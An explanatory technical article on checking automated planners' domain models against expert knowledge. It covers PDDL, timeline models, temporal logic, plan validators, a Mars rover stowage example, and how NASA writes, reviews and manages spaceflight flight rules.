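# Checking a planner's domain model against expert knowledge: written rules, human review and logical constraints

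## What a planner works from

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner searches for actions that lead from a starting state to a goal. It works from a domain model, a formal description of the objects in some part of the world, the states they can be in, the actions that change those states and the constraints on them. The people who write these models sometimes leave things out, so a planner can return a plan that obeys the model but breaks a rule that every engineer on the project takes for granted. Catching such errors means comparing the model, or the plans it produces, with what the experts know. Most of the documented practice comes from spaceflight, where experts write down many of their rules.

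Chrpa and Vallati (2017), in *Knowledge Engineering in Planning*, call the separation of planner and model the main assumption of general-purpose planning. The same planner can route lorries with one model and schedule a telescope with another, and engineers can test the planner and the model separately. They add that researchers have worked hard on planners but given relatively little attention to methods for building models.

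### States, goals and actions

*PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) gives a small example. A truck is in Rome with half a tank of fuel, and a car is in Paris with a full tank. The truck should end up in Paris and the car in Rome. The facts that hold at the start make up the starting state, and the facts that should hold at the end make up the goal.

The only action is to drive a vehicle from one city to another. Its preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, are that the vehicle is in the first city, has a usable road to the second, and has fuel in its tank. Its effects, the facts it changes, are that the vehicle moves from the first city to the second and its fuel drops one level, from full to half or from half to empty. The truck has a direct road to Paris, but the car has to go through Berlin, so the plan has three drives, one for the truck and two for the car. Both vehicles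 arrive with empty tanks, which the goal allows.

Shrinah, Long and Eder (2021), in *D-VAL*, give the standard definitions in set notation. A state $s$ is the set of facts that are true. An action $a$ has a set of preconditions $Pre(a)$, a set of facts it adds, $Add(a)$, and a set it deletes, $Del(a)$. The action is possible in $s$ only if $Pre(a) \subseteq s$, and the state that follows is

$$\gamma(s,a) = (s \setminus Del(a)) \cup Add(a).$$

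Driving the truck to Paris deletes the facts "truck in Rome" and "truck half full" and adds "truck in Paris" and "truck empty". A plan is valid if each action is possible in the state where it is applied and the final state contains the goal.

Any fact missing from the starting state counts as false. If the one line that gives the truck a road from Rome to Paris is deleted, the problem has no solution, because the detour through Berlin takes two drives and the truck has fuel for one. That result would be correct for the model even if the real road exists.

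### Action models in PDDL

Drew McDermott released the Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, in 1998, and the field's planning competitions spread it. *From Capability Models to Automated Planning* (2026) still describes it as the de facto standard input language. A PDDL model comes in two files. The domain file holds the actions, and the problem file holds the objects, starting state and goal of one particular case, so that one domain file can serve any number of problems. With the fuel left out, the drive action comes to four lines:

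```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?v - vehicle ?from ?to - location)
  :precondition (and (at ?v ?from) (accessible ?v ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?v ?from)) (at ?v ?to)))
```

In English, this action means that a vehicle can drive from one place to another if it is at the first place and has a way to get from there to the second. Afterwards it is at the second place and no longer at the first. The question marks introduce variables, which the planner fills with objects from the problem file. The `not` is easy to forget. Without it, the truck would be in Rome and Paris at once, and later actions could use it in either city.

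McDermott's maxim for the language was "physics, not advice", meaning that a model should describe how the world behaves and leave the search to the planner. Fox and Long concede that no model is pure physics, since every model simplifies. Their version of the language, written for the 2002 competition, added numbers and actions that take time. Such an action can have conditions at its start, at its end or throughout, but it can have effects only at its start or end. *The Case for Durative Actions* (2011) argues that this is not expressive enough for complex systems. Suppose an instrument needs a steady platform only for the middle ten seconds of a one-minute operation. Fox and Long handle this by breaking the operation into a chain of shorter actions. This works formally, but an engineer reviewing the model then finds several actions where the real instrument has one.

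### Timelines and tokens

Space agencies have often used another style of model, with time built in. *EUROPA* (Barreiro, Boyce and colleagues, 2012) describes a NASA planning toolkit of this kind, which uses a modelling language called NDDL. The toolkit's technology and its forerunners scheduled observations for the Hubble telescope, controlled the Deep Space One probe and helped plan the Mars rovers' days.

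A timeline is the history of one changeable thing, such as a camera, across the period of the plan. It consists of tokens, each a fact or activity with a start and an end: the camera is off, then warming up, then ready, then taking a picture. A timeline holds one token at any instant. The model's rules state which tokens may follow one another on a timeline and what has to be going on elsewhere in the meantime. *Timelines and Tokens*, a tutorial on NDDL, has a rule for a spacecraft camera that reads, with one variable renamed:

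```
Camera::TakingPicture {
  contained_by(Engine.Off);
  contained_by(Attitude.PointingAt aim);
  aim.target == target; }
```

In plain English, the rule is that while the camera is taking a picture of a target, the engine stays off and the spacecraft stays pointed at that target. The engine has to be off because its vibration would blur the image.

`contained_by` is one of a family of interval relations, usually called Allen relations after the computer scientist James Allen. Readers of these models will mostly encounter four of them.

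| Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| x meets y | y starts at the moment x ends | Warming up meets ready |
| x before y | x ends, and y starts some time later | Warming up comes before the picture |
| x equals y | x and y start together and end together | Turning the spacecraft equals firing the engine |
| x contained by y | x starts and ends within y | The picture falls within an engine-off period |

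Unlike "meets", "before" leaves a gap between the two activities, and something else can happen in that gap. NASA's *modelling temporal relations*, the documentation of a newer planning tool, defines "meets" in the same strict way, with the second activity starting right after the first finishes.

To build a plan, the planner places a token for the goal, here a picture of an asteroid, and applies the rules, which require further tokens, which may require others. The camera must be ready before it takes the picture, so it must first warm up from its initial state, off. The spacecraft must point at the asteroid, so it has to turn, and the engine must fire for exactly as long as the turn lasts and shut off before the picture. The plan is complete when every required token has been placed and no two tokens on the same timeline overlap. A complete plan can still leave the exact times of events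 open. In a toy EUROPA problem, a light is on at time 0 and should be off before time 10, and the plan allows someone to flip the switch at any time from 0 to 8.

In *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*, Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010) distinguish action models, which describe operators that change the world, from timeline models, which describe how decisions about different parts of the world must fit together. Their planner, MrSPOCK, drafts three-month plans for Mars Express, a European Space Agency probe orbiting Mars. Its domain model requires science to take place around the low point of an orbit, maintenance at the high point, and communication when the probe is visible from a ground station. But the rule that maintenance windows must be two to five orbits apart is in the solver's code, so someone who reviewed only the model would not find it.

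### Who knows what

The modeller writes the domain model and knows the planning language. The domain expert knows the real system, such as a spacecraft's power supply, and may never have seen PDDL. The operator runs the system daily and knows which procedures are awkward, which alarms are false and how long things take in practice. One person can fill two of these roles, but this is unusual on a large mission. In human spaceflight, experienced operators and engineers "who are not AI experts" have to write the constraints, according to *Constraint and Flight Rule Management for Space Mission Operations* by Barreiro, Chachere and colleagues.

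Modellers' habits also shape the model. At a 2016 modelling competition that Chrpa and Vallati describe, teams had to model a game in which a hero crosses a dungeon and dies on entering a monster's room without a sword. The competitors split the move action in two, one for a hero with a sword and one for a hero without, and chose preconditions that made the fatal moves impossible. This removes many dead ends from the planner's search, but it departs from the specification, which allows the hero to walk in and die. Chrpa and Vallati conclude that planning experts tend to write "planner friendly" models, which people outside the field may find hard to understand, even though the models should contain those people's knowledge.

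Experts do not always agree with one another. *Apollo Experience Report* (Keyser, 1974) describes a dispute before the first Moon landing. Mission planners found that for some landing sites, ground stations would lose tracking and telemetry (measurements sent from the lunar module) between 50,000 and 20,000 feet. The programme office refused to alter the spacecraft because of weight, schedule and cost. The crew thought voice contact was enough and did not want a constraint on how they pointed the craft. The flight controllers considered continuous data mandatory. Simulations showed that the controllers could do without constant telemetry but needed adequate data for each decision to continue the descent. A modeller who had asked only one of these groups would have written a different rule.

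### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a thing meets its stated specification, while validation means checking that the specification or model matches what the experts know and want. Cesta and colleagues use the engineers' old phrases for these, "building the system right" and "building the right system". For example, the Mars Express probe needs four hours of uplink, the sending of commands from Earth, in every 24. Confirming that a three-month plan provides those hours is verification. Asking the operations team whether four hours in 24 is the right requirement is validation. VAL, the best-known program for checking a plan against a PDDL model, does verification by these definitions, but many planning papers call its job "plan validation".

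A program can find some faults in a model without an expert's help. McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati (2016), in *Issues in Planning Domain Model Engineering*, call a model consistent if some interpretation makes all its assertions true, and a program can reject an action that makes a fact both true and false. Accuracy is harder to check because the model must be true under one particular interpretation, the one that ties its symbols to the requirements. They describe checking it by filling in each action with real objects, translating its preconditions and effects into statements about the application, and asking whether the action could really happen under those conditions and would have those effects.

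The requirements for a domain model may be in diagrams, in English prose or, as McCluskey and colleagues note, only in the minds of the experts. Proving that a model meets its requirements takes a formal statement of both, so when the requirements are informal, a person has to judge whether the two agree, however exact the model is. When the reference is formal, the check can be automatic. D-VAL, a tool that Shrinah and colleagues built, tests whether two PDDL models can solve the same set of problems, and it took less than 43 seconds on every pair they tried. It can show that a rewritten model still solves the same problems as the old one, but experts have to judge whether the old one was right.

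### Rules about time

A flight rule is a written operating rule for a space mission, usually with a reason and a severity class. Engineers and operators agree on each rule through a formal review. One rule for the International Space Station requires the crew to switch off the amateur radios during spacewalks, because the radios' transmissions can degrade the spacesuits' radio links.

*FRESH*, the documentation for a rule checker from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reports that each mission has hundreds to thousands of flight rules and that a common pattern is "do not send command X in condition Y". A program can test such a rule once someone has written it as a constraint in a formal language, usually temporal logic. Formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), a common form, describe a series of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, such as those a program generates by stepping through a plan.

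"Always", written $\mathbf{G}\,p$, means that $p$ holds in the current state and every later one. The radio rule becomes $\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\textit{spacewalk} \wedge \textit{radio on})$, which means that a spacewalk never happens while a radio is on.

"Eventually", $\mathbf{F}\,p$, means that $p$ holds now or in some later state. Cesta and colleagues want every science observation on Mars Express to lead to a transmission to Earth. In LTL, this rule is $\mathbf{G}(\textit{science} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\textit{communication})$. They write it in CTL, a related logic in which time branches, because the rule has to hold in all the possible futures of the model they are checking. Neither version sets a deadline, so a transmission three months later would satisfy both. Specifying "within 24 hours" requires an extended logic that can measure time.

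The formula $p\,\mathbf{U}\,q$, read "$p$ until $q$", means that $q$ holds now or later and that $p$ holds in every state before then. For the spacecraft camera, $\neg\textit{picture}\;\mathbf{U}\;\textit{ready}$ forbids any picture before the camera is ready. It also requires the camera to become ready at some point, so a plan that leaves the camera off all day breaks the rule. An engineer who says "no pictures until the camera is ready" probably does not intend that second requirement, and the modeller then needs a weaker "until", which allows the camera never to become ready as long as it takes no pictures.

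## Why a valid plan can still be wrong

### A rover with its arm out

Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat use a small model of a Mars rover in *Testing Planning Domains (without Model Checkers)*. The rover is either at a place or going between two places, and its instrument can be stowed, unstowed, placed on a target or taking a sample. One of its flight rules is "all Instruments must be stowed when moving", or $\mathbf{G}(\textit{moving} \rightarrow \textit{stowed})$ in LTL. Even a simplified version of this model, with an arm as the only instrument, allows a valid plan that breaks the rule.

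The rover starts at A with its arm stowed. It has to sample a rock at A and end at B. The modeller writes four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| unstow | arm stowed | arm out | arm stowed |
| stow | arm out | arm stowed | arm out |
| sample | at A, arm out | rock sampled | nothing |
| drive | at A | at B | at A |

The drive action should also require a stowed arm, but the modeller has forgotten this. A planner can now return "unstow, sample, drive":

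| Step | State afterwards |
|---|---|
| start | at A, arm stowed |
| unstow | at A, arm out |
| sample | at A, arm out, rock sampled |
| drive | at B, arm out, rock sampled |

The plan is valid because each action's preconditions hold when the action is executed and the last state contains both goal facts, but the rover drives to B with its arm extended.

The safe plan, which stows the arm before driving, is also valid in this model. But it has four actions, and a planner that minimises plan length will always return the three-action plan instead. Safety steps usually take extra time or energy, so a planner that minimises time or energy tends to return the plans that the missing precondition would have ruled out.

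The repair is one extra condition in the drive action:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to - location)
  :precondition (and (at ?from) (arm-stowed))
  :effect (and (not (at ?from)) (at ?to)))
```

After sampling, the arm is out, so the rover must stow it before driving. The shortest plan is now "unstow, sample, stow, drive". Stowing takes the rover to the state "at A, arm stowed, rock sampled", and driving then takes it to "at B, arm stowed, rock sampled".

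This is enough because the drive happens in a single step. If driving took half an hour and the model required a stowed arm only at the start, a valid plan could unstow the arm ten minutes into the drive. To prevent this, the modeller would have to require the arm to stay stowed throughout. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) has a similar example, in which a lift's door has to stay closed throughout each move.

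The single-step drive also makes the flight rule harder to test. No state in the table has the rover moving, so a program that checked for a "moving" fact would never find one and would pass every plan. The program has to treat the rover as moving in the state where the drive begins.

### How errors in a model show themselves

McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati (2017) point out in *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning* that a planner with an inaccurate model will produce flawed plans or none at all. Which happens depends mostly on whether the error makes the model too permissive or too restrictive.

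| Error | Example in the rover model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | Drive does not require a stowed arm | The plan drives with the arm out |
| Missing delete effect | Unstow does not delete "arm stowed" | The plan drives with the arm out, even after the repair |
| Missing add effect | Stow does not add "arm stowed" | After the repair, no plan exists |
| Wrong duration | A 30-minute drive takes 20 minutes in the model | The plan starts the next activity while the rover is still moving |
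| Absent state variable | The model has no facts about the arm | The plan is "sample, drive", and nobody can state the rule in the model's terms |
| Excessive restriction | Drive is possible only before sampling | No plan exists |

Even a very simple model can be missing a precondition. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick, 2020) gives a standard example in which a robot hand stacks blocks. In this model, a block counts as clear when nothing is on top of it, even while the hand is holding it. Only the condition that the two blocks are different prevents the hand from placing a block on top of itself.

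The missing delete effect is harder to spot. After unstowing, the faulty model has the arm both stowed and out. The repaired drive action requires "arm stowed", which is still in the state, so the rover can drive. A program that tests the flight rule on these states would also pass the plan, because its facts come from the same faulty model. A rule that the arm is never stowed and out at once would expose the error. But according to McCluskey and colleagues, PDDL has few built-in ways to state such invariants, and a lot of this knowledge stays implicit.

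When a number in the model is wrong, the direction of the error matters. If the model allots 40 minutes to a 30-minute drive, the rover wastes ten minutes, but if it has to reach B within 35 minutes, the planner finds no plan.

If a model lacks a state variable, editing an action is not enough to fix it. In *Told You That Will Not Work*, Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025) built a program that repairs models from example plans. The modeller supplies positive plans, which work in reality and should be valid, and negative plans, which are valid in the flawed model but fail in reality. The modeller also marks the action that fails in each negative plan. The program looks for the smallest set of changes to preconditions and effects that makes the positive plans valid and makes each negative plan fail at the marked action.

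For the rover, the negative plan is "unstow, sample, drive", which should fail at "drive". Requiring a stowed arm for driving fixes this with one change. Forbidding the rover to drive after it has sampled the rock also takes one change, but it would strand the rover at A. The positive plan "unstow, sample, stow, drive" rules out this second repair.

These repairs use only facts already in the model. The prompts in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) ask a language model to do a similar job and explicitly forbid new facts. If the rover model had no facts about the arm, neither method could express the fix. Basic PDDL also cannot represent durations, so it cannot express a fix that needs them.

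Teams tend to notice when a domain model is too restrictive, because it removes plans. When none are left, the planner returns nothing and someone has to find out why. A model that omits a rule allows plans that the rule would have excluded. When the planner returns one of these, it looks like any other plan, and the team has no reason to reopen the model unless somebody reads the plan with the stowage rule in mind.

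This contrast has exceptions. If there are two routes to B and the model lacks the shorter one, the rover takes the longer one and probably nobody complains. A planner can also fail to find a plan when the model is correct, because the goal may be impossible in reality or the planner may have run out of time. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, note that the search grows exponentially, so there will always be some solvable problems that the planner cannot solve within its time limit.

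The planner may also have a bug. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) used a planner with a machine-checked proof of correctness to test a leading planner, and found that the leading planner sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a given length existed. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) describes a way to certify that a problem has no plan. With such a certificate, engineers can rule out a planner bug and examine the model and the goal instead.

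### Three gaps between planner and expert

Smith and colleagues tested the planner of the Remote Agent, software that controlled the Deep Space One probe for an experiment. Their argument for why a planner's output should be correct has three premises:

1. The planner enforces the model, so every plan it returns is valid.
2. The model entails the requirements, so every valid plan meets the written requirements.
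3. The requirements are complete and correct, so the experts would accept any plan that meets them.

Let $P$ be the plans that the planner returns, $M$ the valid plans, $R$ the plans that meet the written requirements and $K$ the plans that the experts would accept. The premises then read

$$P \subseteq M \subseteq R \subseteq K,$$

and it follows that every plan the planner returns is correct. Any of the three inclusions can fail, so there are three gaps to close.

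| Gap | Rover example | Checks that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Planner to model | A bug makes the planner return "sample, drive", although sampling requires the arm to be out | A plan validator, or a proof that the planner is correct |
| Model to requirements | The stowage rule is on file, but the drive action does not require a stowed arm | Testing plans against the rules, or searching the model for violations |
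| Requirements to expert knowledge | The engineers know that the arm must be stowed, but nobody has written it down | Expert review of the rules in plain English, or experts reading the plans |

The plan "unstow, sample, drive" can fall into either of the last two gaps. If the stowage rule is written down, the plan is in $M$ but outside $R$, and the modeller has to correct the drive action. If the rule isn't written down, the plan is in $R$ but outside $K$, and comparing the model with the written rules won't reveal the error.

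Testing plans against the rules checks the model against the requirements only for the plans tested. Smith and colleagues wanted to prove that their model entailed the requirements, but they judged the problem "almost certainly undecidable in general" and tested a sample of plans instead. Their model included numbers and measured time. For classical models, which have finitely many facts, a program can in principle determine whether the model entails the requirements, though it may take far too long.

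*Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL* (Sheng and Bercher, 2026) studies how hard it is to repair a classical model so that all its plans obey a rule. The paper states rules in a form of temporal logic, because a list of good and bad plans cannot express a rule that covers infinitely many plans, such as "whenever the arm comes out, it goes back in before the next drive". Deciding whether a given number of changes is enough for the repair is PSPACE-complete, like classical planning itself.

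In *A Quality Framework for Automated Planning Knowledge Models*, Vallati and McCluskey describe how someone interprets a domain's requirements to build a model, which a planner then uses to produce a plan. Experts can interpret the requirements very differently. Vallati and McCluskey also link the plan back to the requirements, because an unexpected plan can reveal a requirement that nobody had written down.

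English descriptions can also fail to match the formal text beside them. In the rover model that Raimondi and colleagues print, two comments are swapped. The line that ties the previous journey's destination to the rover's present location has a comment about the start of the next journey, and vice versa. The swap is harmless because both statements are true of the model, but an expert who read only the comments would not be reviewing the code.

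The three inclusions rule out bad plans but not a model that is too restrictive. A model with no valid plans would satisfy $M \subseteq R$ trivially. McCluskey and colleagues therefore define a complete model as one where every plan from the model is acceptable and every acceptable solution corresponds to some plan from the model. Smith and colleagues separately checked that the planner produced a plan in time.

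### What a plan validator proves

A plan validator checks whether a plan is valid under the domain model. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes how the validator VAL does this. VAL checks the plan one action at a time against PDDL files that the paper calls the "ground truth". That term is fair for a benchmark, where the files define the problem, but on a spacecraft project the files themselves may be wrong.

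VAL would accept the plan "unstow, sample, drive" under the flawed rover model but reject it at the third action under the repaired one. The two models describe the same rover and differ by only one line.

VAL can also check constraints on the whole course of a plan. Its King's College London download page, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, lists a version for PDDL3, an extension in which modellers can write such constraints. If the rover model had a fact for "moving" and included the stowage rule as a constraint, VAL would reject the bad plan even with the faulty drive action, but someone would still have to know the rule and put it in the file.

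Formal verification makes the validator itself more trustworthy. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, showed that existing validators had bugs and built one whose correctness they proved in Isabelle/HOL, a program in which a small trusted core checks every step of a proof. Abdulaziz and Koller did the same for plans whose actions take time. Their main theorem is that, for a planning problem $\Pi$ and a plan $\pi$,

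$$\textit{check-plan}(\Pi, \pi) = \text{“valid plan”} \iff \pi \text{ is valid for } \Pi.$$

The problem $\Pi$ consists of the facts, the actions, the starting state and the goal, and it appears on both sides of the equivalence. If its drive action lacks the stowage condition, then by the theorem the validator will accept the plan to drive with the arm out, and a validator that rejected that plan would be faulty.

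The proof also doesn't cover the parser, the part of the program that reads the PDDL files. Abdulaziz and Koller ran their verified validator and VAL on plans for problems from the 2014 planning competition, and the two gave the same verdict every time, so on these problems the proof only gave more reason to trust the verdicts. The verified validator was slower than VAL but never needed more than a second.

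Hill and colleagues object to checking models and plans separately, because "verifying just one aspect still leaves a gap for bugs and errors". They prove plans correct in a logic that also excludes contradictory states, in which a fact is both true and false. That logic would not exclude the arm being both stowed and out, since those are two unrelated facts in PDDL. Their proofs also take the PDDL actions as axioms, so they would not catch the missing precondition either.

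### Why the model cannot be its own standard

Smith and colleagues needed a program that could check whether a plan was correct according to some specification. They could have used the model as that specification, but they saw "little point in validating the model against itself".

Suppose a tester derives checks for the rover's plans from the flawed model. The drive action yields two checks, that the rover was at A before the drive and at B after it, and the bad plan passes both. There is no check that the arm was stowed, because the model lacks that precondition. Testing more plans this way would not help. Such checks can still catch a planner that produces plans that violate its own model, and Smith and colleagues used them for that.

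To judge the model, they wrote a second specification, a small set of requirements in logic, with English versions that spacecraft engineers reviewed. They conceded that this method was "not foolproof", since the requirements might be incomplete or the English might not match the logic.

The planning team also wrote the requirements, so if it misunderstands the spacecraft, it can put the same mistake into both the model and the requirements. If nobody on the rover team knew about the arm, the model would lack the precondition and the requirements would lack the rule, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

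How damaging this is depends on where the errors come from. Suppose the rover can drive forwards, reverse and turn on the spot. The modeller then has to write the stowage condition into three actions, while the flight rule states it once. A modeller who knows the rule might forget the condition in one action, but is unlikely to leave out the rule as well. A second specification therefore catches this kind of slip even if the modeller also wrote that specification. If the modeller does not know the rule, the second specification catches the error only if someone who does know it writes or reviews that specification. The engineers' review therefore matters more than having a second document, and agreement between the model and the specification is weak evidence when the same person wrote both and nobody else reviewed them.

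For robots, Lin and colleagues suggest collecting negative plans by running plans in a simulator or on the robot itself, which depends less on what anyone wrote. If the robot cannot reach an object, the pick-up action fails, whatever the modeller believed. But this works only for errors that cause a visible failure at a particular step. A rover might drive with its arm out many times before anything broke, and a simulator that did not model the strain on the arm's joints would report success every time. For rules about such risks, the team depends on the people who built or operated the hardware, and on whether they wrote down what they know.

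## How experts write down operating rules

NASA's flight controllers work from books of flight rules. According to Barreiro and colleagues, some rules set limits that the controllers must operate within. Others record decisions made in advance, such as how to respond if the Shuttle gets too hot during re-entry, so that the team has less to discuss during the mission. ESA's *Flight rules* describes the same use of a rules manual for Europe's ATV cargo ship. Instead of that manual, astronauts used separate onboard files, much like an airline pilot's checklist, which included the few rules that required them to act.

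Specialists write most flight rules for other specialists. Some rules only define terms, such as when a system counts as "lost" or "degraded", and other rules depend on those definitions. A modeller may need to read several other rules to understand one.

### One complete entry

*Checking Flight Rules with TRACECONTRACT*, by Barringer, Havelund and colleagues, includes a typical flight rule. It concerns a travelling wave tube amplifier (TWTA), which strengthens a spacecraft's radio signal, and the Ka-band modulator, which puts data onto that signal.

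| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Ka-Band TWTA Turn-on |
| Description | The amplifier "shall be turned on 300 seconds before" the modulator |
| Rationale | The amplifier takes 300 seconds to warm up |
| Implementation | Operating procedures and a ground system rule |
| Subsystem | Communications |
| Severity class | B: a violation would cost data needed for full mission success, but the mission would still meet its minimum criteria |
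| Mission phase | All |

The database entry also has an identifier, so that other mission documents can refer to it.

Read literally, the description requires a gap of exactly 300 seconds. The rationale shows that the engineers mean at least 300, because an amplifier that has been on for ten minutes is still warm, so anyone who writes a formal version of the rule needs the rationale too. But even with the rationale, it is unclear whether the modulator must wait another 300 seconds if an operator switches the amplifier off for five seconds and on again, and someone who knows the hardware has to answer that.

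The severity classes run from "safety/mission critical" to "preferred procedure". The implementation field records how the team applies the rule. Barringer and colleagues list four ways: a routine in the spacecraft's software, a check or warning in an operating procedure, a limit in the command and telemetry database, and a check in the ground software. Teams apply some rules in more than one way as a safeguard. The amplifier rule has two implementations, so the number 300 has to be right in at least three places: the entry, the procedure and the ground software.

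### Where rules come from

Barreiro and colleagues name four main sources for the rules of human spaceflight. The contractor supplies a data book on the spacecraft's performance and certified limits. Hazard reports describe dangers that a rule can reduce. The other two sources are engineers' analyses of the spacecraft's systems and what controllers and crew learn in technical meetings, in training and after missions.

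Many rules exist because the spacecraft does not behave as its designers intended. Barreiro and colleagues put these in a separate class called workarounds, which usually arise from software bugs, hardware anomalies or design defects. NASA JPL also lists faults that engineers found during development but did not fully fix before launch, and quirks they decided to accept "as is". A modeller who works only from the design documents will miss all of these, because those documents describe the intended behaviour.

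At NASA, the source of a rule depends on its subject. The *Flight Director Console Handbook* (2006) assigns rules about Shuttle and station subsystems to the Systems Division and rules about orbital mechanics to the Flight Design and Dynamics Division. Payload rules come from the Payloads Division and its customers. Other rules come from programme managers, flight surgeons and specialists in the space environment.

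### Review and late changes

NASA's *Joint Shuttle-ISS Operational Flight Rules Annex* (2006), the rule book for one Shuttle flight to the station, describes how to change a rule. The requester submits the proposed rule and its rationale, worded as they should appear in the book. A flight director coordinates the review and identifies any reviewers who must agree to the change. For generic rules, which apply to all flights, the Flight Rules Control Board then approves, rejects or defers the request. The board defers a request only if a mandatory reviewer has not yet agreed or if the board needs more data or analysis.

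Some rules have the tag [HC], for "hazard control". A change to one of these cannot go into the book until the safety organisation approves a matching change to the hazard documents. There is no similar requirement for planning software. The paper version of the request form has fields for other affected rules and for crew procedures, but none for software that contains the rule.

Each Shuttle flight also had its own rules. A preliminary set came out about seven months before launch and the final set about a month before. Staff made pen-and-ink changes in the last two weeks. After lift-off, the flight director and the mission operations director could approve changes in real time. If a flight-specific rule conflicted with a generic one, the flight-specific rule took precedence. A planner that used only the generic rules could therefore break the rules of a particular mission, or obey a rule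 that no longer applied.

The books changed a lot before launch. The 2006 edition lists changes to more than a hundred rules between 11 May and 31 July. NASA's *Joint Shuttle-ISS Operational Flight Rules Annex* (2007), for a later flight, had a third set of page changes on 4 June, four days before launch. That set affected eleven rules and came eleven days after the previous one.

One of the eleven was the rule for choosing a landing site. NASA had updated its risk analysis and population data, and its estimate of the overall risk from re-entry had improved by about 15 percent. The flight's rule book therefore changed which approaches to the backup landing sites the Shuttle should avoid, where possible, to protect people on the ground. The rationale records the new data, the panel that reviewed the change and the date of its meeting, so a later reader can tell which rules to re-examine if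 the population data change again.

### How many rules there are

Around 2010, Barreiro and colleagues gave these figures for a typical six months of space station operations:

| Type of rule | Number |
|---|---|
| Generic flight rules | 1,000 |
| Flight-specific flight rules | 100 |
| Planning ground rules and constraints | 300 |
| Crew scheduling constraints | 100 |

The last two groups are for the mission planners, who write the crew's daily timeline. Anyone building an automated planner for the station would have to consider all 1,500 entries, although many flight rules cover how to respond to failures and would not restrict an ordinary plan.

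*Real-time monitoring of ECLSS flight rules* (Bell, Kortenkamp and Zaientz), from about the same time, puts the number of station flight rules in the thousands but does not explain how they were counted. NASA JPL's more recent range of hundreds to thousands per mission is for robotic spacecraft and is not broken down by type.

### Two rules for the same radios

The station's rule about amateur radios, flight rule B15-24, has a companion among the planning ground rules, number 3.9.3. Barreiro and colleagues print both.

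| | Flight rule B15-24 | Planning rule 3.9.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | The radios are off | The timeline has a five-minute activity for the crew to turn them off |
| Which radios | Amateur radios in general | An Ericsson and a Kenwood model |
| When | During station spacewalks | Before spacewalks and before "Russian vehicle events" |
| Why | A hazard report and an analysis of interference | Possible frequency interference |

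The flight rule forbids having a radio on during a spacewalk. The planning rule requires an action, with a duration and a place in the order of events. A plan can satisfy one rule and break the other. If the crew turns the radios off at breakfast and someone turns one back on before the spacewalk, the plan satisfies the planning rule but breaks the flight rule. If the radios have been off since the day before and the timeline has no power-down activity, the plan satisfies the flight rule but breaks the planning rule. Neither rule specifies when the crew may turn the radios on again.

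The reasons for the two rules also differ. The hazard report behind the flight rule concerns radio-wave irradiation of the station's Russian segment, while the planning rule mentions only interference. Separately, engineers calculated that the amateur radios could degrade the voice link to a Russian spacesuit by up to 47.2 decibels, a factor of about 50,000 in power, and the link to American suits by up to 23.8 decibels, a factor of about 240. If new radios on other frequencies removed the interference, a planner who had read only the planning rule might think it safe to drop the power-down, even though the irradiation hazard could remain.

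The flight rule is also broader than the interference requires. According to a later account, AMSAT-UK's *ARISS Amateur Radio on the International Space Station* (2015), all the amateur radios had to be off during any spacewalk, although technically only the VHF radios mattered for Russian spacewalks and only the UHF radios for American ones. The rationale helps a modeller read the amplifier rule correctly, but a modeller who worked from the technical reason here would write a looser constraint than the one NASA had approved.

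AMSAT-UK also reports that the VHF and UHF radios had to be off when Russia's Progress and Soyuz craft or Europe's ATV arrived or left, but not for the American Cygnus and Dragon or the Japanese HTV. The ATV docked at the Russian end of the station. A station planner can easily tell whether its arrival was a "Russian vehicle event", but a program needs an explicit list of the vehicles that count.

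### How documents and software drift apart

When Barreiro and colleagues described the process, NASA's teams wrote their rules in Microsoft Word, circulated them by email and merged the versions by hand. Controllers then read the approved text and used it to set up the tools for generating plans, analysing plans and monitoring the spacecraft. When the text changed, someone had to find and update every affected setting.

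If the crew replaces the Ericsson radio with another model, the flight rule still applies because it covers amateur radios in general. But the planning rule names a radio that is no longer there and omits the new one. The crew's power-down procedure and the activity in the planning software may have the same error. If the planning group corrects its rule but nobody updates the software, the plans will still be wrong.

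Different groups also maintained much the same rules, and a change to one set did not automatically reach the other. Barreiro and colleagues call the process "inefficient and error prone" and report that teams often caught inconsistencies late. They give no count of the errors, and they were proposing a tool to replace the process, so it is hard to judge how common the problem was. Barringer and colleagues describe a similar division of labour for command sequences, in which engineers write rules in prose, programmers turn them into code, and both groups then have to check the result, at considerable expense.

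Bell and colleagues translated one station rule by hand, about when a smoke detector is too dirty to use. Their program uses two voltages from the detector and a constant from the rule to calculate how close the detector is to its alarm level, as a percentage. It then averages this percentage over time. Between 40 and 50 percent, the detector needs servicing, and above 50 percent it has to be off. The program compares this result with telemetry showing whether the detector is off.

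They connected the program to live telemetry from the station, and it monitored a detector successfully. The real data never broke the rule, so they also made a file of false readings that did, and the program detected the violation. This showed that the translation worked for the rule as it stood. But the program was another copy of the rule, so if the board lowered the limit from 50 to 45 percent, the program would keep using 50 until someone changed it.

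### ConFRM

Barreiro and colleagues designed the Constraint and Flight Rule Management system (ConFRM) to keep each rule in one central database and generate the documents and software settings from it. Each rule has a permanent identifier, because its name can change and its number may be assigned late. Besides text and a rationale, a rule can contain numerical limits for monitoring software and formal descriptions of activities for planning software.

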